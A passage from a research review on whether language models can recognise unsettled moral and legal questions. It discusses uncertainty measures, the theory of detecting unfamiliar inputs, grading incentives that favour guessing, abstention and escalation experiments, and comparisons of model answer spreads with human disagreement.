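People can be divided in both ways too. On one question, half of all lawyers may be sure the answer is yes and half sure it is no, while on another, every lawyer may be undecided. If each version of a model imitated one lawyer perfectly, the first question would produce only mutual information and the second only expected entropy, yet both questions are unsettled. In the panel of model interpreters that He and colleagues used to measure ambiguity, each interpreter returned a plain verdict, so all of the panel's entropy was mutual information. Under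 the standard interpretation, that entropy would reflect ignorance, but He and colleagues treat it as a sign that the rule is ambiguous.

In the last row of the table, neither quantity indicates disagreement, even if people are bitterly divided. There is also some evidence that these numbers depend heavily on the model. Across 32 open models, Kwon and colleagues found that confidence on trolley problems varied more between models than within any of nine moral dimensions, and they attribute the uncertainty mainly to architecture and training. The amount of human disagreement does not depend on the model, so at most a few of those models can have been measuring it accurately. Entropy may still correlate with human disagreement, but that has to be checked against human judgments.

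### Unfamiliar questions and unsettled ones

Another approach is to look at the question instead of the answer, and refer whatever looks unlike the training data. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish this "novelty rejection" from "ambiguity rejection", in which a system abstains because it can't work out the right label for a case, however familiar the case is. The two come apart for normative questions:

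| | Settled | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | May a shop refuse to serve customers because of their race? | Should assisted dying be legal? |
| **Unfamiliar** | How many days does a small town's by-law allow for appeals against a tree-felling order? | Does a gift of "my photographs" in a will include pictures that an AI system generated of the family? |

A perfect novelty detector would refer both questions in the bottom row and neither in the top row, so it would handle only two of the four correctly.

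Ambiguity rejection sounds more promising, but it groups together cases that are ambiguous for different reasons. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that the information given may not determine the label, or the model may be too simple to learn the true pattern. The first may only mean that a fact is missing. More training data of the same sort fixes neither problem, so a question that stays ambiguous after extensive training may still have a clear answer.

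Novelty itself is hard to detect. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), many detectors test whether an input produces unusual internal features or an unconfident prediction, and neither is the same as coming from a different distribution. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every setting if it sees only familiar ones during training. Detection can fail when the two kinds of input overlap, because the same input may come from either source, but it can also fail when they don't overlap.

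Intuitively, a finite set of familiar examples never shows where the familiar region ends. An input between two examples could be a familiar case that happened not to come up, or something new. To rule out either possibility, the algorithm must assume something about how the data are arranged.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out which assumptions make it possible to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They used a weaker standard of success, under which the number of examples needed can vary from case to case without a fixed limit. Even by this standard, it is not enough that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Detection becomes possible if some minimum distance also separates them, or if the probability of either kind of input also changes smoothly. They suggest that real data may often have such properties,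 which would explain why detectors work reasonably well in practice.

Normative questions are probably not so regular. "May I drive my car in the park?" and "May I drive my toy car in the park?" differ by one word, but only one of these questions is settled. Still, these theorems don't show that recognition is impossible. They apply when the algorithm has no examples of what it must detect, and researchers can collect unsettled questions and train a classifier on them alongside settled ones. The theorems become relevant again when a new kind of dispute resembles nothing in the collection.

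### Does training reward guessing?

Even a model with good internal estimates may not act on them. Kalai and colleagues argue that both stages of training push models towards confident answers. In the first stage, a model learns to match the distribution of text, but some facts follow no pattern it could learn. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

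Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Under this grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however low the model's confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of training on mathematics problems, where a model earns a reward only if its final number matches the answer key.

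Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.9$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 9. Abstaining therefore scores 1 point less than a correct answer and an error scores 10 less, which gives the same threshold rule and numbers as before. Rewarding abstention during training also seems to help. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But that experiment used questions with verifiable answers, and a confidence target also requires an answer key. *I-CALM* (2026) separates research on whether models know a verifiable answer from research on questions where abstaining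 is the correct response, and both remedies belong to the first kind.

The argument doesn't extend directly to questions without an answer key. Kalai and colleagues assume that every plausible response is either valid or an error. If "yes" and "no" are both valid answers about the toy car, a model that confidently answers "yes" makes no error by their definition, even though it presents an open question as settled. And a test made up only of questions with answer keys can't reward guessing on questions without them.

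Never being rewarded for declining to answer could indirectly affect how a model handles contested questions, if the habit of answering carries over to them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that the habit does carry over to tasks where declining would be correct. This is plausible, but it depends on how training generalizes, and other parts of training can have the opposite effect. GPT-3.5, for example, opened most of its answers to controversial questions with a disclaimer. For open-ended answers, the incentive depends on whether the raters, human or model, prefer a firm opinion or a balanced survey.

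Right-or-wrong grading can even encourage models to recognize unsettled questions if the answer key includes "this is unsettled" as a correct answer, as the Australian clinical test does for equipoise. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to the key marking a question as unsettled. Flagging the question then scores 0.7 points on average, while any definite answer scores at most 0.3. The model is still guessing whether the test's author considered the question settled.

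## Experiments that let a model decline or escalate moral questions

A model may internally represent a question as contested and still answer it as if it were settled. Researchers can test what a model does in practice by asking it a moral question and letting it avoid the decision, for example by flipping a coin or passing the question to a person. The results seem to conflict. In one study, models rarely flipped a coin when choosing which of two patients should get a kidney. In another, they passed most dilemmas about self-driving cars to a person.

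### Moral questions in AbstentionBench

Two datasets from 2023 supply the most relevant questions for the older tests. Known-Unknown Questions, by Alfonso Amayuelas and colleagues, mixes questions that have known answers with questions that don't, and sorts them into types. One type is "controversial", and others cover unsolved problems and future events, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. The dataset is general, so its controversial questions are not necessarily moral ones.

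Every scenario in MoralChoice, by Nino Scherrer and colleagues, is a moral choice, with one short sentence of context and two possible actions. According to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), 687 of the scenarios have low ambiguity, and 680 have high ambiguity, meaning both actions break some moral rule. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives an example of each. In the high-ambiguity scenario, your terminally ill mother asks you to help her die, and you can assist or refuse. In the low-ambiguity one, you are a surgeon performing a risky operation, and you can follow procedures or make a critical mistake.

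Because the two halves have the same format, a tester can measure both misses and false flags. But a conflict between rules doesn't always make a question unsettled. If you can only get an injured stranger to hospital by breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch, each option breaks a rule, but you should obviously help the stranger. The surgeon's choice is much easier, because there is no reason to make a critical mistake. A model could handle scenarios like the surgeon's perfectly and still wrongly flag the question about the stranger as unsettled.

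Kirichenko and colleagues included both datasets in AbstentionBench, their test of 20 models on 20 datasets. They sort the questions into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, missing context, unclear intent and subjective questions. MoralChoice and the controversial questions belong to the subjective scenario, which covers questions whose correct answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience. This scenario also includes a request for film recommendations based on the user's personal data, which the model does not have. A score on the subjective scenario is therefore an imperfect measure of how a model handles moral questions.

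A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, graded the replies. It was instructed to count a reply to a subjective question as an abstention if the reply said there is no single objective answer or set out several perspectives. This is closer to flagging the question as unsettled than to refusing to answer, so the results are more relevant to this report. The grader agreed with human labels on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. However, its instructions also included the correct label for each question, with a warning that the label might be noisy. This may have biased the grader towards finding abstentions where the label called for them, so the true miss rates could be higher than reported.

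Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 73% on subjective questions but seems to have done worse on moral dilemmas. When the maintainers of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, re-ran the benchmark on this model, its recall was 47% on the moral dilemmas in MoralChoice and 75% on all types of Known-Unknown Questions together. The re-run used at most 100 questions per dataset, so the MoralChoice figure probably rests on about 50 dilemmas.

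The re-run also casts some doubt on how selectively the models abstained. Kirichenko and colleagues report that most models rarely abstained on questions that had an answer, but in the re-run, 46% of the abstentions across all datasets were on such questions.

Their best-known finding is that training models to reason at length cut abstention by an average of 24 percentage points. Abstention recall fell from 66% to 46% when Llama 3.3 70B became a reasoning model and from 71% to 43% when Qwen 2.5 32B did. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) found smaller losses in newer models. Reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered recall by 2 to 4 points in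 three Qwen3 models, though by 17 points in a small Llama model. These averages come mostly from factual questions, so the effect on moral ones could differ.

Developers have since replaced all the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested somewhat newer ones on the controversial questions and found a recall of 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for Gemini 3. These scores look much better, but they probably come from only 14 questions, since all three are multiples of one fourteenth, to the nearest percent. If so, Claude missed two questions and GPT-5.2 missed one.

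The sample may also have been easy. Pan and colleagues' own model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to abstain, had a recall of 93% in this comparison but only 70% on the same type of question in their main results. Gemini 3 got only half of the answerable questions right, but not because of the "severe over-abstention" they blame. By their own figures, it abstained here only on questions that called for it. They give no result for MoralChoice because they report one dataset for each scenario and chose the controversial questions for the subjective one.

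### Choosing between two kidney patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on cases in which two patients need the only available kidney. In the first experiment, the model or person knows each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Nine of the 14 cases vary only one of these, and the other five involve trade-offs. Each model answered the whole set 60 times, with its earlier answers still in the conversation.

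People went against the majority choice in 17.3% of their answers, and models did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs. For a model, "majority" must mean the model's own usual choice, because some models consistently disagreed with most people about dependents and still had low rates. Llama 3.3 70B was the most consistent, departing from its usual choice in about 2 of 840 answers.

These figures compare a crowd of people with one model asked the same question repeatedly, so it is not surprising that the crowd varies more. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a model's lack of variety matters because a single deployed model may answer many such queries. That is a reasonable worry about deployment, but it doesn't tell us much about whether the model recognizes that a question is unsettled. For example, a doctor who would always choose the younger patient may know that her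 colleagues disagree with her.

The next experiment is more relevant because it added a third option, flipping a coin. People used this option across the whole range of cases, while models used it in very few. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin more often than the other models but still much less often than people. Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Models rarely chose these either, though the wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

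I would hesitate to treat the human rate as the right one.

People were indecisive at fairly similar rates across the cases. If they flip the coin about as often when the patients differ in only one attribute as when several considerations conflict, their coin flips don't indicate how contested a case is. Some of them may just object to ranking patients.

Another experiment in the same study had better cases for testing recognition. In some of them, one patient was better placed on every attribute, and more than 90% of people typically agreed. Others were trade-offs that had divided people in earlier research. The models matched the human majority in the clear cases and often departed from it in the controversial ones. But the models couldn't choose to flip a coin in this experiment, so we can't tell whether they would have done so only in the controversial cases.

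They also tried to teach models when to be indecisive. They took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, fine-tuned four open models on 30 of each person's decisions, and tested the models on the other 10. When flipping a coin was an option, the best of the four, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 66% of the decisions correctly, up from 45% before training. All four models chose the coin fairly often after training, though none had before.

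The trained models mostly flipped the coin in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were on cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. The training therefore changed how often the models were indecisive much more than it taught them when to be. The data may be partly responsible. A decision tree and a small neural network trained on the same decisions also reached only 64% and 67%, which suggests that individual people's choices are hard to predict from the patients' details. If one person flips a coin and another makes a choice in the same case, a model given only those details can't match both.

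### Acting on an answer or escalating it

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave models another option, passing the decision to a human. In their main experiments, models predict whether a guest will cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers rated a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a user preferred. Each case has a recorded outcome, so these experiments test uncertain predictions rather than questions with no settled answer. But they show how readily each model escalates in general, which matters for interpreting its behaviour on moral dilemmas.

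Each test is a two-turn conversation. In the first turn, the model reads a case, makes a prediction and explains it in a sentence. In the second, it sees its own prediction and decides whether to implement it or escalate. The first turn usually also contains an accuracy signal, such as the fact that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had their loans approved. Varying the signal let DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju see how confident a model needs to be before it acts.

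They summarize this with an implicit threshold, the accuracy at which a model escalates half the time. All eight models escalated less when the signal was stronger, but the thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on a straight-line fit, the model would escalate more often than not even if it were certain to be right. Size and family didn't predict the threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points above the larger GPT-5-mini's.

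When a model isn't told how accurate it is, it has to rely on its own estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred this estimate from the model's behaviour. Suppose a model escalates 30% of loan cases without being told its accuracy, and also escalates 30% when told that its accuracy is 85%. They would infer that its own estimate is about 85%. If it is actually right 75% of the time, it is overconfident. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

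Telling a model how much worse an error is than an escalation can help, at least if the model also reasons at length. Under the threshold rule, if an error is four times as bad as an escalation, a model should act only when its accuracy is above 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right decision in 62% of cases by default, 64% when told how much worse errors were, 62% when allowed to reason, and 79% with both. For GPT-5-mini, the two together raised the figure from 65% to 87%.

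Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations showing how to read the accuracy from the signal and compare the expected cost of acting with the cost of escalating. After training, the model made the right decision essentially 100% of the time, even on the film task, which it had not been trained on.

Without the signal, the figure fell to about 84% on the two tasks tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%. When one error counted as much as four escalations, this number often fell on the wrong side of the threshold, and only 48% to 68% of decisions were right. So the training taught the model to apply the threshold rule to a probability that someone else supplies, and nobody has such a probability for the toy car in the park.

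### Does escalating a dilemma show recognition?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested six of the models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should save. In one, the car will kill two elderly pedestrians if it stays on course and three passengers if it swerves. The models escalated 68% to 100% of these dilemmas, depending on the model and whether it got a signal. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that the models recognize the decisions as inherently uncertain, partly because the signal made little difference to most models.

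A simpler explanation fits most of the models. The table compares each model's threshold on the other four tasks with its behaviour on the dilemmas. "Accuracy" is how often the model predicted the respondent's choice when it had the signal.

| Model | Threshold on other tasks | Accuracy on dilemmas | Escalated with signal | Escalated without signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 61% | 68% | 71% |
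| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 70% | 93% | 91% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 66% | 84% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | 68% | 98% | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | 65% | 97% | 94% |

Five of the six models have thresholds well above their accuracy on the dilemmas. They would probably escalate most hotel bookings too if they could predict those only 65% to 70% of the time, so their escalations don't show that they recognized anything distinctive about moral dilemmas. The signal's small effect is also unsurprising, since a model that escalates 98% of cases can hardly escalate more.

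Qwen3.5-9B is better evidence for recognition. Its accuracy with the signal was above its threshold, so on the other tasks it would probably have acted more often than not, yet it escalated 68% of the dilemmas. Something about the dilemmas made it more cautious, but this may have been the prospect of people dying, which none of the other tasks involves, or the moral subject matter. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models abstained often on a moral reasoning task even though they were more accurate on it than on science and mathematics tasks.

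Testing similar cases that have a clear answer would help to distinguish these explanations. For example, a car might have to choose between hitting a pedestrian and swerving safely into an empty lane. If a model acts in this case but escalates the original dilemma, it is responding to more than the danger or the topic. If it escalates both, it may just be cautious whenever lives are at stake. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju included no such cases.

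Content filters kept GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano out of this experiment. The range of 68% to 100% might well have started lower with GPT-5-mini included, because it was the model most willing to act on the other tasks. Among the remaining models, the one with the lowest threshold also escalated the fewest dilemmas.

### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both studies. It gave the most uniform answers of any model in the kidney cases, yet it escalated nearly every Moral Machine dilemma. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain why they seem so decisive in one study and so hesitant in the other.

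The two experiments gave models very different ways to avoid choosing, and neither offered both. The kidney study let models flip a coin, with no option to pass the case to a doctor or an ethics committee, while the Moral Machine experiment let them escalate to a person. A coin flip still decides who gets the kidney, so a model might recognize a case as contested but consider a coin an irresponsible way to resolve it. Escalating leaves the decision to a person, which may seem safe whatever the question.

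The order of the questions differed too. In the kidney study, a model could either choose a patient or flip a coin, whereas in the Moral Machine experiment it gave its prediction first and could then also escalate. The second question explicitly invited the model to reconsider whether to act, though its earlier commitment might otherwise have made it stick to its answer. In the kidney study, the models' earlier choices stayed in the conversation, and a run of firm choices may have encouraged another.

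The two studies also used different tasks. The kidney models had to choose who should get the organ, while the Moral Machine models had to predict a survey respondent's choice. A Moral Machine model could escalate because it is uncertain what the respondent would want, even if it treats the moral question as easy.

Other research confirms that abstention depends heavily on whether the prompt allows it. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gave eight models two-option dilemmas with no explicit way to decline. When the questions were put directly, six of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose an option at least 99.8% of the time. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, telling one small model that it could abstain raised its recall on AbstentionBench from 43% to 63%.

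Models may also choose an explicit abstention option when it is wrong. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to multiple-choice questions that all had a correct answer. A small model chose it for 7% of the questions in a science test before further training, and for 87% after one form of preference training. On a test with only unsettled questions, this change could easily have looked like a great improvement in recognizing them.

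Current models also have strong habits of answering or abstaining. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on factual multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised the abstention rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. The test involved missing answers rather than contested norms, but the same habits would affect a moral test. A model like Astra could appear very good at spotting dilemmas just because it abstains often, and one like Terra could appear very bad at it because it rarely abstains.

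A researcher could test how much of the conflict between the kidney and Moral Machine results comes from the format by giving the same models the same cases in both formats. Each kidney dilemma would be paired with a similar case that has a clear answer. The models could sometimes flip a coin and sometimes defer to a human expert, with each option offered both before and after they state a choice. A model that recognizes unsettled questions would abstain more often on the dilemmas than on the clear cases in every format, however often it abstains overall.

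## Experiments that compare a model's spread of answers with human disagreement

The kidney and self-driving-car experiments let models avoid choosing. Other researchers make a model answer every time, then compare the distribution of its answers with many people's judgments on the same question. They treat a question as unsettled when the people who judged it were divided. If the model's answers divide on the same questions, it may have picked up on the disagreement.

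### How the comparison works

Suppose 100 people judge whether someone acted acceptably, and 55 say yes and 45 say no. A researcher asks a model the same question 100 times, in a fresh conversation each time, and it says yes 98 times. The simplest way to measure how far the model's answers are from the people's is the gap between the two shares of yes answers, |0.55 − 0.98| = 0.43, or 43 percentage points. A test that compared only the majority verdicts would count the model as correct.

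On a second question, 98 of the 100 people say yes, and so does the model in 98 of its 100 answers. The gap is zero, but the model answered the first question the same way, so its answers don't distinguish the contested question from the clear one. A model that said yes half the time to every question wouldn't distinguish them either, but its gap would be only 5 points on the first question and 48 on the second.

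To recognize contested questions, a model must vary its answers more on them than on clear ones, but its shares of yes and no answers need not match the human shares. Researchers can calculate the variance of each set of answers, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share saying yes, and check whether the model's variance rises and falls with the human variance across many questions. The variance is 0.25 for the 55–45 split and 0.02 for the 98–2 split. A model that predicts yes shares of 10% and 20% for two questions where the human shares are 40% and 50% is off by 30 percentage points on both, but it still correctly ranks the second question as more contested.

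The result also depends on how the researcher obtains the model's distribution. The researcher can sample a verdict many times, as in the example, or read the probabilities the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no". If the model answers immediately, these probabilities roughly match the shares that a very large number of samples would give. A researcher can also ask the model what share of people would say yes, or pool the answers of several models.

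Repeated sampling has the same weakness as the first kidney experiment, since a model can recognize a disagreement and still give the same verdict every time. The amount of variation also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. Developers can change this setting without retraining the model.

### Everyday dilemmas

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) used 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that also supplied the anecdotes in *Scruples*. In one, someone can afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but has two children to think of. The team kept the comments that judged the poster either right or wrong, about 32 per dilemma. The dilemmas fall into five groups of almost equal size, based on the share of commenters who took the majority side, from 50–60% to 90–100%.

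The commenters read the original posts, but the models read neutral summaries written by GPT-4o-mini. The team used summaries because models tend to side with whoever tells the story and may have memorized some of the posts. Readers of the summaries mostly agreed with readers of the originals about basic facts, such as who the narrator was and what the dispute was about, but the summaries could still have left out a detail that swayed the commenters.

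Each of ten models then judged every dilemma as many times as people had. The average gap between the models' split of verdicts and the human split was about 25 points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. Pooling all the models reduced it to 22. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender didn't bring the gap below that of the plain GPT models. The models came close to the human split when more than 90% of commenters agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas the gap rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the pool. Russo and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that the models often settled on one verdict for these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

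For an evenly divided dilemma, a gap of 34 points means that the model gave the same verdict about 84% of the time. Averaged over all the dilemmas, the GPT models did no better than a predictor that always outputs "50–50" or one that always gives the majority verdict. Because the dilemmas are spread evenly across levels of consensus, either predictor would have an average gap of roughly 25 points.

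One would expect the same decline on divided dilemmas from a model that gives equally firm verdicts on everything. The decline shows that the models don't reproduce human disagreement, but not whether their answers vary slightly more when people disagree. Temperature also had a large effect on the gap. At the lowest setting, where a model nearly always repeats its answer, GPT-4o-mini's gap was 34 points instead of 25, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 41 instead of 29.

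Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave. They sorted the values mentioned in the explanations, such as autonomy, care and honesty, into 60 categories. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 82% of the models' mentions and only 35% of people's. This could help explain the models' firm verdicts, since someone who always gives the most weight to autonomy will resolve many family disputes the same way.

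These models are now old, but newer ones seem more decisive. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 22 models about the ambiguous dilemmas in MoralChoice, 60 times each. Earlier models often gave mixed answers to a given dilemma, while recent ones such as GPT-5.1 mostly gave the same answer. Models with more than 100 billion parameters were within 10 points of an even split on 6.5% of the dilemmas, compared with 17% for small models.

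Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. On 12 of the 20, the human vote was within 20 points of an even split. The team classified the human vote on each dilemma as "break the rule", "keep the rule" or "ambiguous", and did the same for the models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human category on 50% of the dilemmas and GPT-4o-mini on 65%.

### Varying the values a model applies

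Russo and colleagues tried to bring the models' answers closer to people's with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each topic, such as family or money, they estimate how often people mention each of the 60 values. They then randomly draw a profile of a few values, each with a weight, and values that people mention often are more likely to be drawn. The model has to judge the dilemma by that profile alone. Repeating this with a new profile for each answer produces a distribution of verdicts.

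This reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. Always predicting a 50–50 split would also miss by about 5 points on those, so the overall figure is more informative. The method can only reach 8 overall by giving mixed verdicts on contested dilemmas and firm ones on clear dilemmas. The profiles depend only on the topic, so this difference must come from how the model applies them. Presumably, stealing from a toddler is wrong under almost any set of values, while the answer about the brother's tuition depends on whether family duty or autonomy matters more.

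This suggests that a model could recognize an unsettled moral question by checking whether the verdict would change if a reasonable person weighed the considerations differently. The model can do this even when it is sure of its own view.

With only about 32 answers per dilemma, even a model that gave each verdict with exactly the human probability would miss an evenly divided vote by about 7 points on average, just by chance. A gap of 5 is therefore surprisingly small and worth replicating. On 300 dilemmas that the team had not used to build the value categories, the method still reduced the gap from 24 points to 11. Those dilemmas came from the same forum, so they don't show whether the profiles would work for a different community.

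A user also normally sees one reply rather than 32, so the team tested a version that merges several profiles into a single explanation. In a study, 100 people rated the merged explanations as reflecting more perspectives than the ordinary ones, 4.5 compared with 4.1 on a seven-point scale. They preferred the merged explanations overall only 52% of the time.

### Asking for the split directly

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared sampling a model's answers repeatedly with asking it what share of annotators would choose a label. The annotators had judged whether posts were hate speech, what kind of emotion comments expressed, and which chatbot replies were more helpful. The hate speech task is the closest of these to a normative question, because annotators had to apply a written definition to borderline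 cases.

In 95% of 120 comparisons that differed only in the method, the model's variance followed human variance more closely when the model stated a share than when it answered ten times. Sampling ten answers was usually better at identifying the majority label.

Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that knew the split was 55–45 should therefore have given the majority label all ten times, which would look like a complete failure to notice the disagreement. The same problem affects any study that infers awareness of disagreement from repeated verdicts.

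The team also compared ordinary chat models, trained on human preferences between replies, with DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models built on the same underlying models. Training for the reasoning models rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. On items where at least a third of annotators dissented, the reasoning models came closer than the chat models to the human split in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely helped. Asking the chat models to reason step by step did help, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

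Ni and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 40 items where the reasoning and chat models disagreed. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model treated all annotators as applying the guidelines the same way, while the chat model took into account how people's backgrounds might lead them to different answers. This could be because training on problems with a single answer teaches a model to look for one.

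However, the divided items are a poor test of recognition, because the researchers selected them for being divided. Always predicting 50% would have missed by at most 17 points on these items, while the language models missed by 19 to 29 points on average. On a random sample, where a model has to identify the divided items, the reasoning models did not differ significantly from the chat models in how well their variance tracked human variance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that reasoning models underestimate how divided people are than that they can't tell which items divide people.

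Neither type was very good at predicting how much people disagreed. On the random sample, the best correlation between model and human variance was 0.46 for hate speech and 0.23 for chatbot replies, where 1 would be perfect. A much smaller model trained on thousands of human labels reached 0.55 for hate speech but only 0.02 for chatbot replies.

### Disagreement between models

A researcher can also check whether different models disagree with one another. The best evidence that this works comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The three researchers and 13 models labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written rules. One task was to decide whether a speech presented climate change as a security threat, and another was to decide whether a party manifesto used moral rhetoric.

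Coders in these tasks classify text and don't make moral judgments. They can decide that a sentence contains a moral appeal without deciding whether the appeal is right. The tasks are more like deciding what counts as a vehicle under the ban on vehicles in the park. For example, coders had to decide whether a politician's routine thanks to a colleague counted as "emotive rhetoric".

Nakamura and colleagues compared each model with one of three coders, separating the texts where the other two coders agreed from those where they disagreed. In the seven studies where the coders were more consistent, the models agreed with the first coder on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of those where they disagreed. When two coders disagree on a yes-or-no label, the third is always in the majority, so 66% is how often the models matched a two-to-one majority. Copying one of the three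 coders at random would give 67%, so the models behaved much like one more coder on these texts.

The models also disagreed more with each other on these texts. The measure was $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answered yes, so it is 0 when they all agree and 0.5 when they divide equally. It averaged 0.075 where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they split, which is about what an 11–2 vote would give. Even where the coders disagreed, most of the models usually gave the same answer, so a user would have to treat a couple of dissenting models as a warning.

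A group of 165 crowd workers labelled a selection of the same texts, and they also disagreed more where the models did. Their labels are a useful check because the three researchers were testing their own hypothesis and might have been biased in judging which texts were ambiguous.

Repeated answers from a single model were much less useful. The team ran seven of the models ten times on every text and recorded whether the label ever changed. The table shows how well a changed label would flag the texts on which the coders disagreed.

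| Model | Miss rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 59% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% | 2% |

When the prompt was repeated unchanged, only GPT-OSS, Llama and Qwen2.5 14B changed their labels significantly more often on the texts that divided people, and even they missed most of those texts. Across 64 versions of the prompt, six of the seven models varied more on the divided texts, including Qwen2.5 7B, whose answers to the repeated prompt had shown no such difference. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still be sensitive to small changes in wording on difficult cases.

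Comparing models only helps if they differ in the ways people do, and there are signs that their moral verdicts don't differ enough. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and models judge 500 short moral scenarios. Pairs of people agreed on 88% of the verdicts, and pairs of the three leading models on 91%. That difference is small, but the models were far more alike than people in the reasons they gave. When two people explained judgments about everyday wrongs, the moral principles they selected had an average overlap of 0.42, where 1 means identical lists, compared with 0.69 for the leading models.

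*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found a larger difference on another task, judging whether an argument changes someone's mind. Eight models agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with people. Pooling models had also helped only a little with the Reddit dilemmas. A panel of models can be nearly unanimous on a question that divides people, and medical models can be unanimous and wrong. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a question is settled, though disagreement among capable models is a reason to look at it more closely.

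### What a matching split leaves open

Even a model that predicted every human vote might not recognize unsettled questions, because the public can be divided on a question that experts consider settled. Suppose a forum splits 55–45 on whether a landlord may keep a deposit to pay for repainting, but the local statute plainly forbids it. A model that matches the forum would treat the question as unsettled, though any housing lawyer could answer it. Conversely, nearly everyone may think a will's wording is clear, while lawyers know that courts have read the same phrase in two ways.

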